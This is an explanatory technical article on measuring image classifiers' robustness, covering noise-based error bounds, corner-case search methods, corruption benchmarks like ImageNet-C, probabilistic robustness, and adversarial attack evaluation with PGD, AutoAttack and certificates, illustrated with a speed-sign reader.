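Ford and colleagues have a second argument that does not assume a flat boundary. It uses the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. According to this theorem, among all sets that noise hits with the same probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest noisy images within any given distance of it. So if a share *μ* of noisy images are errors, and *μ* is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*), whatever the shape of the error set.

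The bound is the same expression as before, but it now measures distance from a typical *noisy* image instead of the clean photograph. With a 1% error rate at *σ* = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. The clean image may be much further away. For example, a classifier could be right within a distance of 5.7 from the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. About 1% of the noisy images would fall beyond that distance, and a typical one would stop about 0.16 short of it. The theorem would hold, yet no attack on the clean photograph could succeed with a change shorter than 5.7. Nobody has suggested that real networks look like this, but the example shows why the claim about clean images depends on the measurements and not on the theorem.

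The theorem implies that a model must fail on no more than 3 in 10 million noisy images at *σ* = 0.1 to keep half of them at least 0.5 away from every error. The five models that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so they could hardly become harder to attack from noisy images without also making fewer errors in noise.

### One formula, two very different scales

The two readings are compatible because, under the formula, a small change in distance corresponds to a very large proportional change in error rate. The table applies the formula to a flat boundary and an input of 3,072 values at *σ* = 0.1.

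| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 11 |
| 8 in 10²⁴ | 1.00 | 5.5 |

From the second row to the fourth, the error rate falls by a factor of about 35,000, but the length of the change an attacker needs only about doubles. An engineer worried about sensor noise would call this a vast improvement, while one worried about attacks might see little benefit.

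So a measurable error rate is good evidence of a nearby adversarial example, as Ford and colleagues argue. Finding no errors in noise is much weaker evidence that there is no such example, which is the danger Sutton and colleagues describe. Suppose testers try a million noisy copies of a photograph and see no errors. They can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in a million, which means a flat boundary would be at least about 0.45 away. An attacker could still succeed with a change one-twelfth as long as the noise. Testers could never confirm the last row of the table by random sampling, because they would need more than 10²³ noisy copies to see a single error.

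Sutton and colleagues' cat picture illustrates both points. The random changes that caused 83 errors in 2,000 had a length of 19.4, or about 0.35 per value. For that error rate of about 4%, the formula puts the boundary at a distance of about 0.6, but the attack on the same picture had a length of 1.94. The attack followed a single direction, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance. Either the boundary bends or, quite possibly, a more thorough search would have found an error much closer. The errors from the noise therefore suggested that the attack was a poor one, while random changes no longer than the attack revealed almost nothing on any of the images.

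### Disturbances that are not random noise

The formula holds only for noise with no preferred direction, and many of the disturbances that a sign reader meets have one. A thin pale haze might add about 0.1 to every value in the image. This change has the same length as the noise, 5.5, but it moves all the values together. If the wall is 0.5 away, the haze crosses it when 9% of its movement points that way. Random noise would reach 9% only in a five-standard-deviation event, but whether haze does depends on how much the network relies on overall brightness, which can't be worked out from the dimension of the image. Loss of contrast is similar, since it moves every value towards the same grey. Ford and colleagues themselves found that training on noise made networks worse in fog and at low contrast.

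Rotating an image also moves it a long way in this space. Turning a sign by ten degrees changes the pixel values along every edge of its digits, though a person sees the same sign. The picture itself determines the path, which may cross several boundaries or none.

A faint disturbance can do more harm than its length suggests if it differs from the noise in the formula. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy photographs and tested it on severely noisy ones. It classified 57% correctly when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used published copies with the same type of noise that had then been JPEG-compressed. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had designed the compression to fool the network.

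The formula doesn't apply to rare content, such as a ball rolling out from behind a parked car. A photograph of that scene isn't an altered version of one the network already classifies correctly, so there is no change whose length can be compared with *d*.

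## How are corner cases found and failure rates measured?

Testers can find failures by looking for inputs that are likely to cause them, but to measure a failure rate they have to sample inputs in the proportions in which the system will receive them, regardless of whether the network handles them correctly.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

Suppose the developers of the sign reader have a month of unlabelled camera footage, too much to look through, and want to start with the images that least resemble the training data. Comparing pixels works badly, because two photographs of the same sign can differ in nearly every pixel. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) instead compares the network's internal activity. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its *activation*. The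 list of a layer's activations for an image is the image's *activation trace*.

*Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA) turns these traces into a score for a new image *x*:

1. Run the network on *x*, and record the activation trace and the label it outputs.
2. Among the training images that get the same label, find the one with the closest trace. Call this image *a*, and the distance between the traces of *x* and *a* dist₁.
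3. Among the training images with any other label, find the one whose trace is closest to that of *a*. Call the distance between these two traces dist₂.
4. Divide the distances: DSA(*x*) = dist₁ / dist₂.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The sign reader outputs "80" for a new image with the trace (5, 5). The closest training image labelled "80" has the trace (2, 1), so dist₁ is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The closest image to that training image among those with a different label is a 30 sign at (8, 9), so dist₂ is √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the score is 5/10 = 0.5. A clear photograph of an 80 sign, with the trace (2.6, 1.8), is 1 away from the same training image and scores 0.1. The developers should look at the image that scored 0.5 first.

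The method uses the network's own label in step 2 because nobody has labelled the new image. As a result, it can miss some errors. If the network misclassifies a snow-covered 30 sign as 80, and its trace falls among those of ordinary 80 signs, dist₁ is small and so is the score.

Ouyang and colleagues tried three changes to adapt the score for finding corner cases. First, they measured dist₂ from the new image itself instead of from image *a*. In the example, the new image is 5 away from the 30 sign, so its score rises to 5/5 = 1, as it should for an image halfway between the two classes. They then replaced the individual training images with the average of each class, because a single unusual training image close to *x* could make the score misleadingly low. Their last version uses a local average instead, for example of the 20 nearest neighbours.

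They judged each version by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen misclassified image higher than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | Original score | Local-average version |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| The same digits under four kinds of attack | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
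| Photographs of metal castings, some defective | 0.799 | 0.991 |

The figures for unattacked digits and castings come from the last layer examined, where the scores generally worked best. The network misread 83 of the 10,000 digits. The original score ranks an average of about 240 correctly read digits above each misread one, and the local average reduces this to about 34. The improvement on castings looks larger but is less certain, since the network misclassified only about 15 of the 715 test images.

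An image can get a high surprise score without being a corner case. Some of the highest-scoring digits were illegible to people too, and Kim and colleagues warn that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. The score also doesn't show where an image came from. They also used surprise to detect adversarial examples, with AUCs of up to 1.00 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. Someone still has to check whether a flagged image belongs to the operating domain and whether anyone tampered with it.

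The method also has practical weaknesses, which *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) examines. Choosing a different layer of the same network can lower the AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.99 to 0.82. Retraining the network can also change the scores considerably, because training involves random choices. The calculation is also slow. Comparing 10,000 test images with 60,000 training images takes around 600 million distance calculations, but Weiss and colleagues wrote an equivalent program that cut the running time by up to 97%.

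### Searching for images on which networks disagree

Surprise adequacy ranks existing images, while *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) alters images until several networks trained for the same task disagree on them. It uses the disagreement to spot errors without labels for the new images. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

The search starts from a *seed*, an existing image that all the networks give the same label, *c*. The program picks one network, *j*, at random and changes the image so as to increase

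Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − *λ*₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + *λ*₂*f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the confidence of network *k* that the label is *c*, and the sum covers every network except *j*. Increasing the first term keeps these networks predicting the original label, while the second term pushes network *j* towards a different label. The third term, *f*ₙ(*x*), is the activation of a neuron *n* that no earlier test image has activated, and the numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ balance the three terms. Each step follows the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the total.

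Without further restrictions, this search could produce the finely tuned pixel patterns of a textbook attack, so Pei and colleagues allow only changes that imitate real conditions. To imitate changes in lighting, the program can only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, which leaves one of the thousands of directions in which the image could otherwise change. In other settings, it can cover part of the image with a rectangle or add several small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

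They tested three networks on each of five datasets, three of images and two of malware. Using 2,000 seed images per run and changing only the lighting, they found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each ImageNet network and between 1,720 and 1,930 for each driving network. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

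These numbers are not failure rates, because the program chose each image's brightness to produce a disagreement, and ordinary daylight is not selected that way. Pei and colleagues call the number of such images a poor measure of test quality for vision tasks, because tiny changes to one failing image can yield many more with the same cause. The term for inactive neurons is meant to make the images more varied. In one experiment on MNIST, it reduced disagreements from 871 to 776, but the new images differed more from their seeds. Kim and colleagues object that counting activated neurons gives little information about which individual inputs are worth testing.

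DeepXplore can't find an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues think such errors are unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. This seems optimistic when the networks learn from the same photographs. Three sign-recognition networks trained on dry Bavarian roads could all misread a snow-covered sign in the same way, and DeepXplore would record no disagreement. Pei and colleagues also use majority voting to label the new images automatically, which has a similar weakness because the outvoted network may be right.

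### Checking images that a generator has made

A *generative model*, a program that has learned from many pictures how to produce new ones, can alter a whole scene. It can put snow on a road or move a sign behind a tree, which changes in brightness and black rectangles can't do. Such a model typically turns a list of numbers into an image, and testers can vary the numbers until the classifier makes a mistake. But the more freely they change the image, the less certain they can be that its old label still applies. If the generator gradually closes the gaps in the "3" of a 30 sign, the sign becomes an 80. A classifier that then outputs "80" is correct, but an automatic test that still uses the label "30" would record a failure.

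*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses human assessors to check for this. The testers start from seeds that the classifier labels as expected and generate images that it appears to misclassify. Several people then independently judge whether each image is *valid*, meaning recognisable as part of the classifier's input domain, and whether each valid image still has its seed's label. Suppose a generator produces 200 apparent failures for the sign reader. If people judge 160 to be pictures of speed limit signs, and 120 of those still show the original limit, the testers have 120 confirmed failures.

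Human checks of generated inputs are slow, so testers would like to automate them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared automated validators with people across several generators. The validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, although not all of these had kept their expected label. The validators agreed with human judgements 78% of the time and had more difficulty with visually rich datasets. The 84% is therefore only a rough guide to how many inputs a person would accept, and street scenes are probably harder to validate automatically than most inputs.

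A generated image can be valid but very unlikely to occur. Most people would recognise a 30 speed-limit sign under a metre of snow in July, but the sign reader may never encounter one. To count such an image as a corner case, testers must also check that its conditions lie within the operating domain. They need information from outside the generator, such as weather records, to know how often those conditions occur.

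### Test sets with simulated disturbances

Testers can estimate how well a network copes with fog by adding computed fog to every image in a labelled test set, including those the network would classify easily. The best-known collection of such images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. *BIRD* (2025) describes its 19 types of disturbance, which fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Testers often hold out four of the 19 to check whether a network trained on the other 15 copes with unfamiliar types. Each type has five levels of severity, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that ImageNet-C applies every type and level to the complete ImageNet validation set, so each photograph has 95 disturbed versions. Robust accuracy under a given disturbance is the share of images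 with that disturbance that the network classifies correctly.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C in 2026, but it has several problems. Its most severe level of corruption can destroy the information needed to classify the image. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves this level out because the corruption often hides the object. Including such images would penalize the network for errors that a person would also make.

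Training on ImageNet-C or similar alterations can teach a network to cope with those types of disturbance but not others, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports. ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), a later collection than ImageNet-C, therefore added ten new types.

Newer networks have often seen similar disturbances even if nobody trained them for the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the large image collections gathered from the web already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Recent networks score so highly on the older tests that it is unclear whether they handle unfamiliar conditions better or have just seen the test disturbances during training. SwordBench gives some support for this, as only two of the 19 types, Gaussian noise and the similar shot noise, consistently lowered accuracy across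 the networks it examined. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions that should be unfamiliar even to networks trained on web images, and measured in a laboratory how well people recognised the distorted images. The human results help to show whether a network fails because of its own weakness or because the image is too damaged.

LAION-C's distortions are deliberately unfamiliar, which makes it a better test than ImageNet-C of how a network copes with something new. ImageNet-C can still be useful for other purposes, such as measuring the sign reader's error rate in fog. For that measurement, it does not matter if the training data contained fog, as long as the test images are different. The more serious problem is whether computed fog resembles real fog. Small details can matter, such as the JPEG compression that Ford and colleagues found in the published noisy images.

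None of these disturbances covers rare content. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also uses ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. These images have no undisturbed originals, so the testers compared accuracy on them with accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. A drop in accuracy could therefore come partly from the choice of objects and poses, not only from the artistic style.

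### Weighting the conditions by how often they occur

A plain average of error rates across the disturbances in a test set can be used to compare networks, but it is not the failure rate in use, because it treats fog and night rain as equally common. On a given road, one may be twenty times as common as the other. To get a failure rate, testers multiply the error rate in each condition by the share of images taken in that condition during use, then add the results.

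Suppose the sign reader works in three conditions:

| Condition | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 97.9% | 1% | 0.979% |
| Fog | 2% | 20% | 0.400% |
| Night rain | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | | **1.43%** |

The unweighted mean of the three error rates is 23.7%, more than sixteen times the rate the sign reader's owners should expect. On a coast where 20% of images have fog and the share with night rain is unchanged, the same network would have an overall error rate of 4.85%.

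Testers should report the error rate for each condition alongside the weighted total, because the total can hide serious weaknesses. The sign reader is wrong half the time in night rain, but eliminating all of those errors would lower the overall rate only from 1.43% to 1.38%, so developers might well decide not to bother. Errors in night rain may also have worse consequences, because the driver is less likely to notice a misread sign.

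### Choosing the amount of noise from the data

Sometimes testers don't know which disturbances a system will meet, or how strong they will be. Siedel and colleagues developed a measure for this situation, *minimal separation corruption robustness* (MSCR), which takes the amount of noise from the dataset itself. Siedel and colleagues calculate it like this:

1. Find the two samples from different classes that are closest together, and halve the distance between them. Call the result *ε*_min.
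2. Measure the clean accuracy, *A*_clean, on the unmodified test images.
3. Add random noise to each test image, with every change up to the limit *ε*_min equally likely, and measure the robust accuracy under this noise, *A*_noise.
4. Calculate MSCR = (*A*_noise − *A*_clean) / *A*_clean.

Siedel and colleagues halve the distance so that the noisy versions of two samples from different classes cannot overlap. In principle, a classifier could then label every sample correctly both with and without noise, so they interpret a negative MSCR as an avoidable loss of accuracy. An MSCR of −10% means that the classifier loses a tenth of its clean accuracy when noise is added.

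On CIFAR-10, the distance between two images was measured as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two closest images from different classes are 0.212 apart. Half of this is *ε*_min, 0.106, or 27 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Networks were trained with different amounts of noise, 20 times for each amount, and the results were averaged.

| Noise limit in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under noise up to 0.106 | MSCR |
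|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The positive values at the bottom mean that these networks did better on noisy images than on clean ones. Siedel and colleagues' explanation is that misclassified images tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so noise has a good chance of pushing them to the correct side. Correctly classified images lie further away, especially in a network trained on noise, so noise seldom pushes them across the boundary.

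MSCR can therefore be misleading when choosing between networks. The network with the highest MSCR, trained with noise up to 0.15, has the lowest clean accuracy and also gets fewer noisy images right than the network trained with noise up to 0.07. Its score is high because its clean accuracy is low. Siedel and colleagues divide by clean accuracy to separate robustness from accuracy, but anyone selecting a network also needs to see its accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

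Another weakness is that *ε*_min depends on a single pair of images. Adding more images can never increase it, and one mislabelled near-duplicate could reduce it to almost zero. The limit also has no physical meaning, and accuracy did not change abruptly around it in the experiments. Siedel and colleagues recommend testing with the actual disturbances when these are known.

Their experiments also provide evidence on whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy, as some researchers believe. With very light training noise, up to 0.01, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 91.68% to 91.93%. This difference was not statistically significant over 20 runs, and Siedel and colleagues treat it only as a suggestion. They had firmer results on a simple dataset with two input values and two classes, where they could do 1,200 runs. Training noise raised the clean accuracy of a random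 forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, from 99.53% to 99.78%, which cut the number of errors by more than half. So noise training doesn't always reduce accuracy, but results from a dataset with two input values are weak evidence about images with thousands. The class separation didn't help to find the best amount of training noise, which was nearly twice *ε*_min on the simple dataset but less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

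### The probability that a prediction stays correct

MSCR summarises a whole test set. *Probabilistic robustness* starts from one image and gives the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random change. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *δ* a change drawn from a stated distribution *ω*, the probabilistic robustness is

PR(*x*) = P(*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*), with *δ* drawn from *ω*.

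Testers can estimate probabilistic robustness by applying many random changes to an input and counting how often the network's output is still correct. If the sign reader correctly reads 9,990 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph, its probabilistic robustness for that photograph is about 99.9%. The average over many images describes the network as a whole, and the PRBench benchmark compares training methods partly by this average. On the corresponding adversarial measure, an image scores 1 if no permitted change causes an error and 0 if any does.

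The measured failure rate depends on the noise distribution *ω* as much as on the network. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the noise may depend on the image. For example, a camera may produce more noise in dark areas, and motion blur depends on how fast an object is moving. If testers use the same noise everywhere, they may get a precise failure rate for a kind of noise that the camera never produces.

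### What a test without failures shows

A perfect test record can't rule out very rare failures, but it does limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this record at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A thousand tests without a failure show only that the rate is below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, testers need about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim.

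These tests must be independent, and it is easy to overestimate how many are. At 30 images a second, a camera records three million images in less than 28 hours of driving. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, and a long drive along one motorway in sunshine may amount to only a few hundred separate tests. If developers correct a failure and then retest on the same images, the second result isn't independent evidence either, because they have adjusted the network to those images.

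A large test set can also contain few images of a rare condition. If night rain accounts for 0.1% of images, three million random images include only about 3,000 in night rain. Even if the sign reader gets all of them right, its error rate in night rain could be as high as 0.1%, a thousand times the limit for all conditions together. To measure performance in night rain more precisely, testers have to collect extra images of it and weight the result by how often night rain actually occurs.

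### Estimating very rare failures

When a computer can generate the noise, testers can estimate low failure rates without running millions of random trials. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trace this idea to the 2019 work that first formally defined probabilistic robustness. That work used *multi-level splitting*, a 1950s method that breaks the probability of a rare event into a series of larger probabilities, which are easier to estimate.

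For the sign reader, testers could start with 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. They measure how close each copy comes to an error by subtracting the score for "30" from the highest score for any other label. The closest 100 copies set a threshold that random noise passes about 10% of the time. From these 100, the testers make 1,000 new copies by small random changes to the noise, following rules that preserve its original distribution above the threshold. The closest 100 of the new copies set a stricter threshold, which noise that passed the first one passes about 10% of the time. If the testers reach the errors after six such rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method uses thousands of noisy copies instead of the millions that plain sampling would need.

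This method needs only the network's outputs, though later methods that also use its internal calculations are more efficient. Multi-level splitting relies on the scores starting to change as the noise approaches an error. If the only errors lie in a small isolated region and the scores around it look safe, the copies may never find it, and the estimated rate will be too low. The method also can't correct for a wrong noise distribution, so a precise estimate under Gaussian noise is of little use if the real problem is drizzle on the lens.

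### When nobody knows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues address this last problem by replacing the single distribution with a set of possible ones. Their measure, *non-parametric probabilistic robustness* (NPPR), is the lowest probabilistic robustness that any distribution in the set gives. If the only restriction on the set is the size of the change, NPPR equals adversarial robustness, because the set then includes a distribution that always produces the worst change.

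To estimate how often a classifier remains correct under small random disturbances, Wang and colleagues train a second, small network to generate them. Training adjusts the disturbances to cause as many errors as possible, while a limit on the change to each pixel keeps them small. The program draws each disturbance at low resolution from a mixture of several bell curves and smoothly enlarges it to the size of the image. After training, the researchers draw new disturbances for test images and count how often the classifier remains correct.

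The table gives results for two standard networks on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value may change by up to 16 of 255 steps. Each figure is a share of the images that the network classifies correctly without a disturbance.

| Type of change | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Learned random disturbances (NPPR) | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

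ResNet18 does better than ResNet50 under uniform noise and worse under the learned disturbances, so the choice of distribution can change which network looks more robust. Part of the gap between the two NPPR values may come from the estimator. When Wang and colleagues used ResNet18 to guide the disturbances for both networks, ResNet50's value fell to 80.1%, which was still higher than ResNet18's but by much less.

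These estimates are also less cautious than the definition of NPPR suggests, because a search that stops short of the worst distribution gives a value that is too high. In another experiment with ResNet18, disturbances that depended only on the correct label reduced the value to 65%. Disturbances that could depend on both the label and the image should have done at least as much damage, but the value was 76%. The second search therefore missed the worst distribution, and neither figure is a guaranteed minimum.

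For an engineer, the most useful part of NPPR may be the requirement to say which distributions are possible. A disturbance generator trained against a particular network can learn patterns that no camera or weather would produce, which may make the resulting robustness value far too pessimistic for ordinary use. If engineers use measurements of real cameras to limit the set to plausible camera noise, the lowest robustness value across that set is a sensible cautious estimate.

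## How is resistance to deliberate attacks measured?

Testers measure resistance to attack by searching for the worst change an attacker could make, rather than by drawing changes at random. The search needs rules, because an attacker who may change anything could replace a picture of a 30 sign with a picture of an 80 sign. Testers set these rules in a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

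### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose, such as "80" for a speed limit sign that reads 30. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues point out that the makers of a malware detector may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

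In a *white-box* test, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its learned numbers. In a *black-box* test, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues describe how to run white-box tests, since a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, but the reverse doesn't follow. Like cryptographers, they assume that the attacker knows the method and that only a key is secret. Such a secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A fixed list of random numbers added to the network's output would be a poor secret, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

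Attacks on images are usually limited in how much they may change each pixel value (*L*∞). The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each red, green and blue value may go up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the overall change has a straight-line length of 1.74, about a third of the length of the random noise that the flat-boundary sign reader withstood.

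Stating the limit makes a claim of robustness testable. Suppose researchers claim that a defence withstands changes with a straight-line length of up to 1.5, and someone breaks it with a longer change that moves no pixel value by more than 0.1. Carlini and colleagues would call this useful research because it suggests that the defence may have little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

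### From one step to many

A white-box attacker can use the same calculation that trained the network. Training reduces the *loss*, a number that is high when the network has little confidence in the correct label, by adjusting the network's internal numbers. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) does this in one step:

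*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss, and *ε* is the limit. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every value moves by the full 8/255 in whichever direction increases the loss.

These tiny changes add up. Suppose the score for "30" exceeds the score for "80", and changing any pixel value by 1 would change this lead by 0.01. Changing one value by 8/255 reduces the lead by only 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 values by that amount, each in the direction that reduces the lead, reduces it by 0.96.

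If the boundary is flat, no permitted change reduces the lead more than this single step. Real boundaries can bend, so the best direction at the original photograph may be the wrong one halfway along. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

1. Start with a random change *δ* within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient for the altered image, and move every pixel value by a small amount *α* in the direction that increases the loss.
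3. If a value is now more than *ε* from its original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

*δ*ₜ = proj(*δ*ₜ₋₁ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x* + *δ*ₜ₋₁))).

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, treat FGSM as the one-step case of this formula. They use steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. A pixel with an original value of 100 that starts the attack at 103 might move to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, which is over the limit, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 106.

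Testers run the attack on every test image and measure the network's robust accuracy under that attack, which is the percentage of images it still classifies correctly. Images that it misclassifies without any attack also count as failures. If a network misreads 6 of 100 photographs and the attack succeeds on 20 more, its robust accuracy is 74%. Another measure is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that search for this change.

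### Why a stronger attack can lower the score

The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. With a limit of 8 steps in either direction, each pixel value can take up to 17 levels, so a small CIFAR-10 photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. PGD checks only a few dozen of them. Any error it finds proves that the image is vulnerable, but a better attack may succeed where PGD fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

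The bound can be quite loose. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives these results for one defended network on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
| FGSM | 60.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.70% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

The network is the same in every row, so a developer who ran only FGSM would overestimate its robustness by at least 12 percentage points. The error can be much larger. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on FGSM examples had a clean accuracy of 84.89% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack.

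A defence can also disrupt the search without removing any errors, which researchers call *gradient masking*. Suppose the sign reader rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before it classifies an image. A tiny change to a value usually doesn't change the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network still misreads the same images, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can search for them by estimating the missing gradient from queries to the system, or by calculating it as if the rounding were smooth.

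### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

*AutoAttack* runs four attacks on each image, and the image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety of attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that the attacks have run for long enough. Fixed settings also prevent developers from making their defence look good with a badly tuned attack.

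AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. But a fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every new defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for *adaptive* attacks, whose designers study why existing attacks fail against a particular defence and build a new one to get around it. RobustBench regards the two approaches as complementary. It publishes the AutoAttack score alongside the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found. In three CIFAR-10 entries, the difference is easy to see:

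| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (strongest version) | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal activity, which disturbs the gradient, so the attackers calculated the gradient using a smooth substitute for this step. For the second defence, they computed altered images on the undisguised network it was built from, then tried them on the defended one. For the third, they relied largely on repetition, running Square Attack from 30 fresh starts.

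Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and RobustBench argues that nobody can standardise them. It therefore restricts its leaderboard to networks that AutoAttack can test fairly well, which excludes those that make random choices or run an optimisation while classifying. For most entries the two scores are the same. This may mean that AutoAttack found nearly all the errors, or that nobody has tried hard to find more.

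### What a certificate adds

A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change alters the network's label for a particular image. One simple way to obtain it is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With a limit of 0.03, a pixel value of 0.50 enters as the range from 0.47 to 0.53. If a neuron doubles one pixel value with this range and subtracts another with the same range, its output must lie between 0.41 and 0.59. The calculation continues through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for "30" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the limit can succeed.

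The ranges tend to become too wide along the way because the method allows combinations of values that cannot occur together. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% by proof, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images undecided.

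This precision greatly reduced the network's accuracy on unmodified images, to only 44.73%. A certificate for small pixel changes also does not cover tape on a sign or fog. But for changes within its limit, it is the only result here that a future attack cannot overturn.

### Current scores

The highest scores on RobustBench in 2026 are:

| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Date |
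|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | April 2026 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | July 2026 |

The CIFAR figures are best known values. The ImageNet figure is an AutoAttack score for a MeanSparse network, taken from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of 186 RobustBench entries. It may be too high, because adaptive attacks lowered the scores of the top MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by more than two points.

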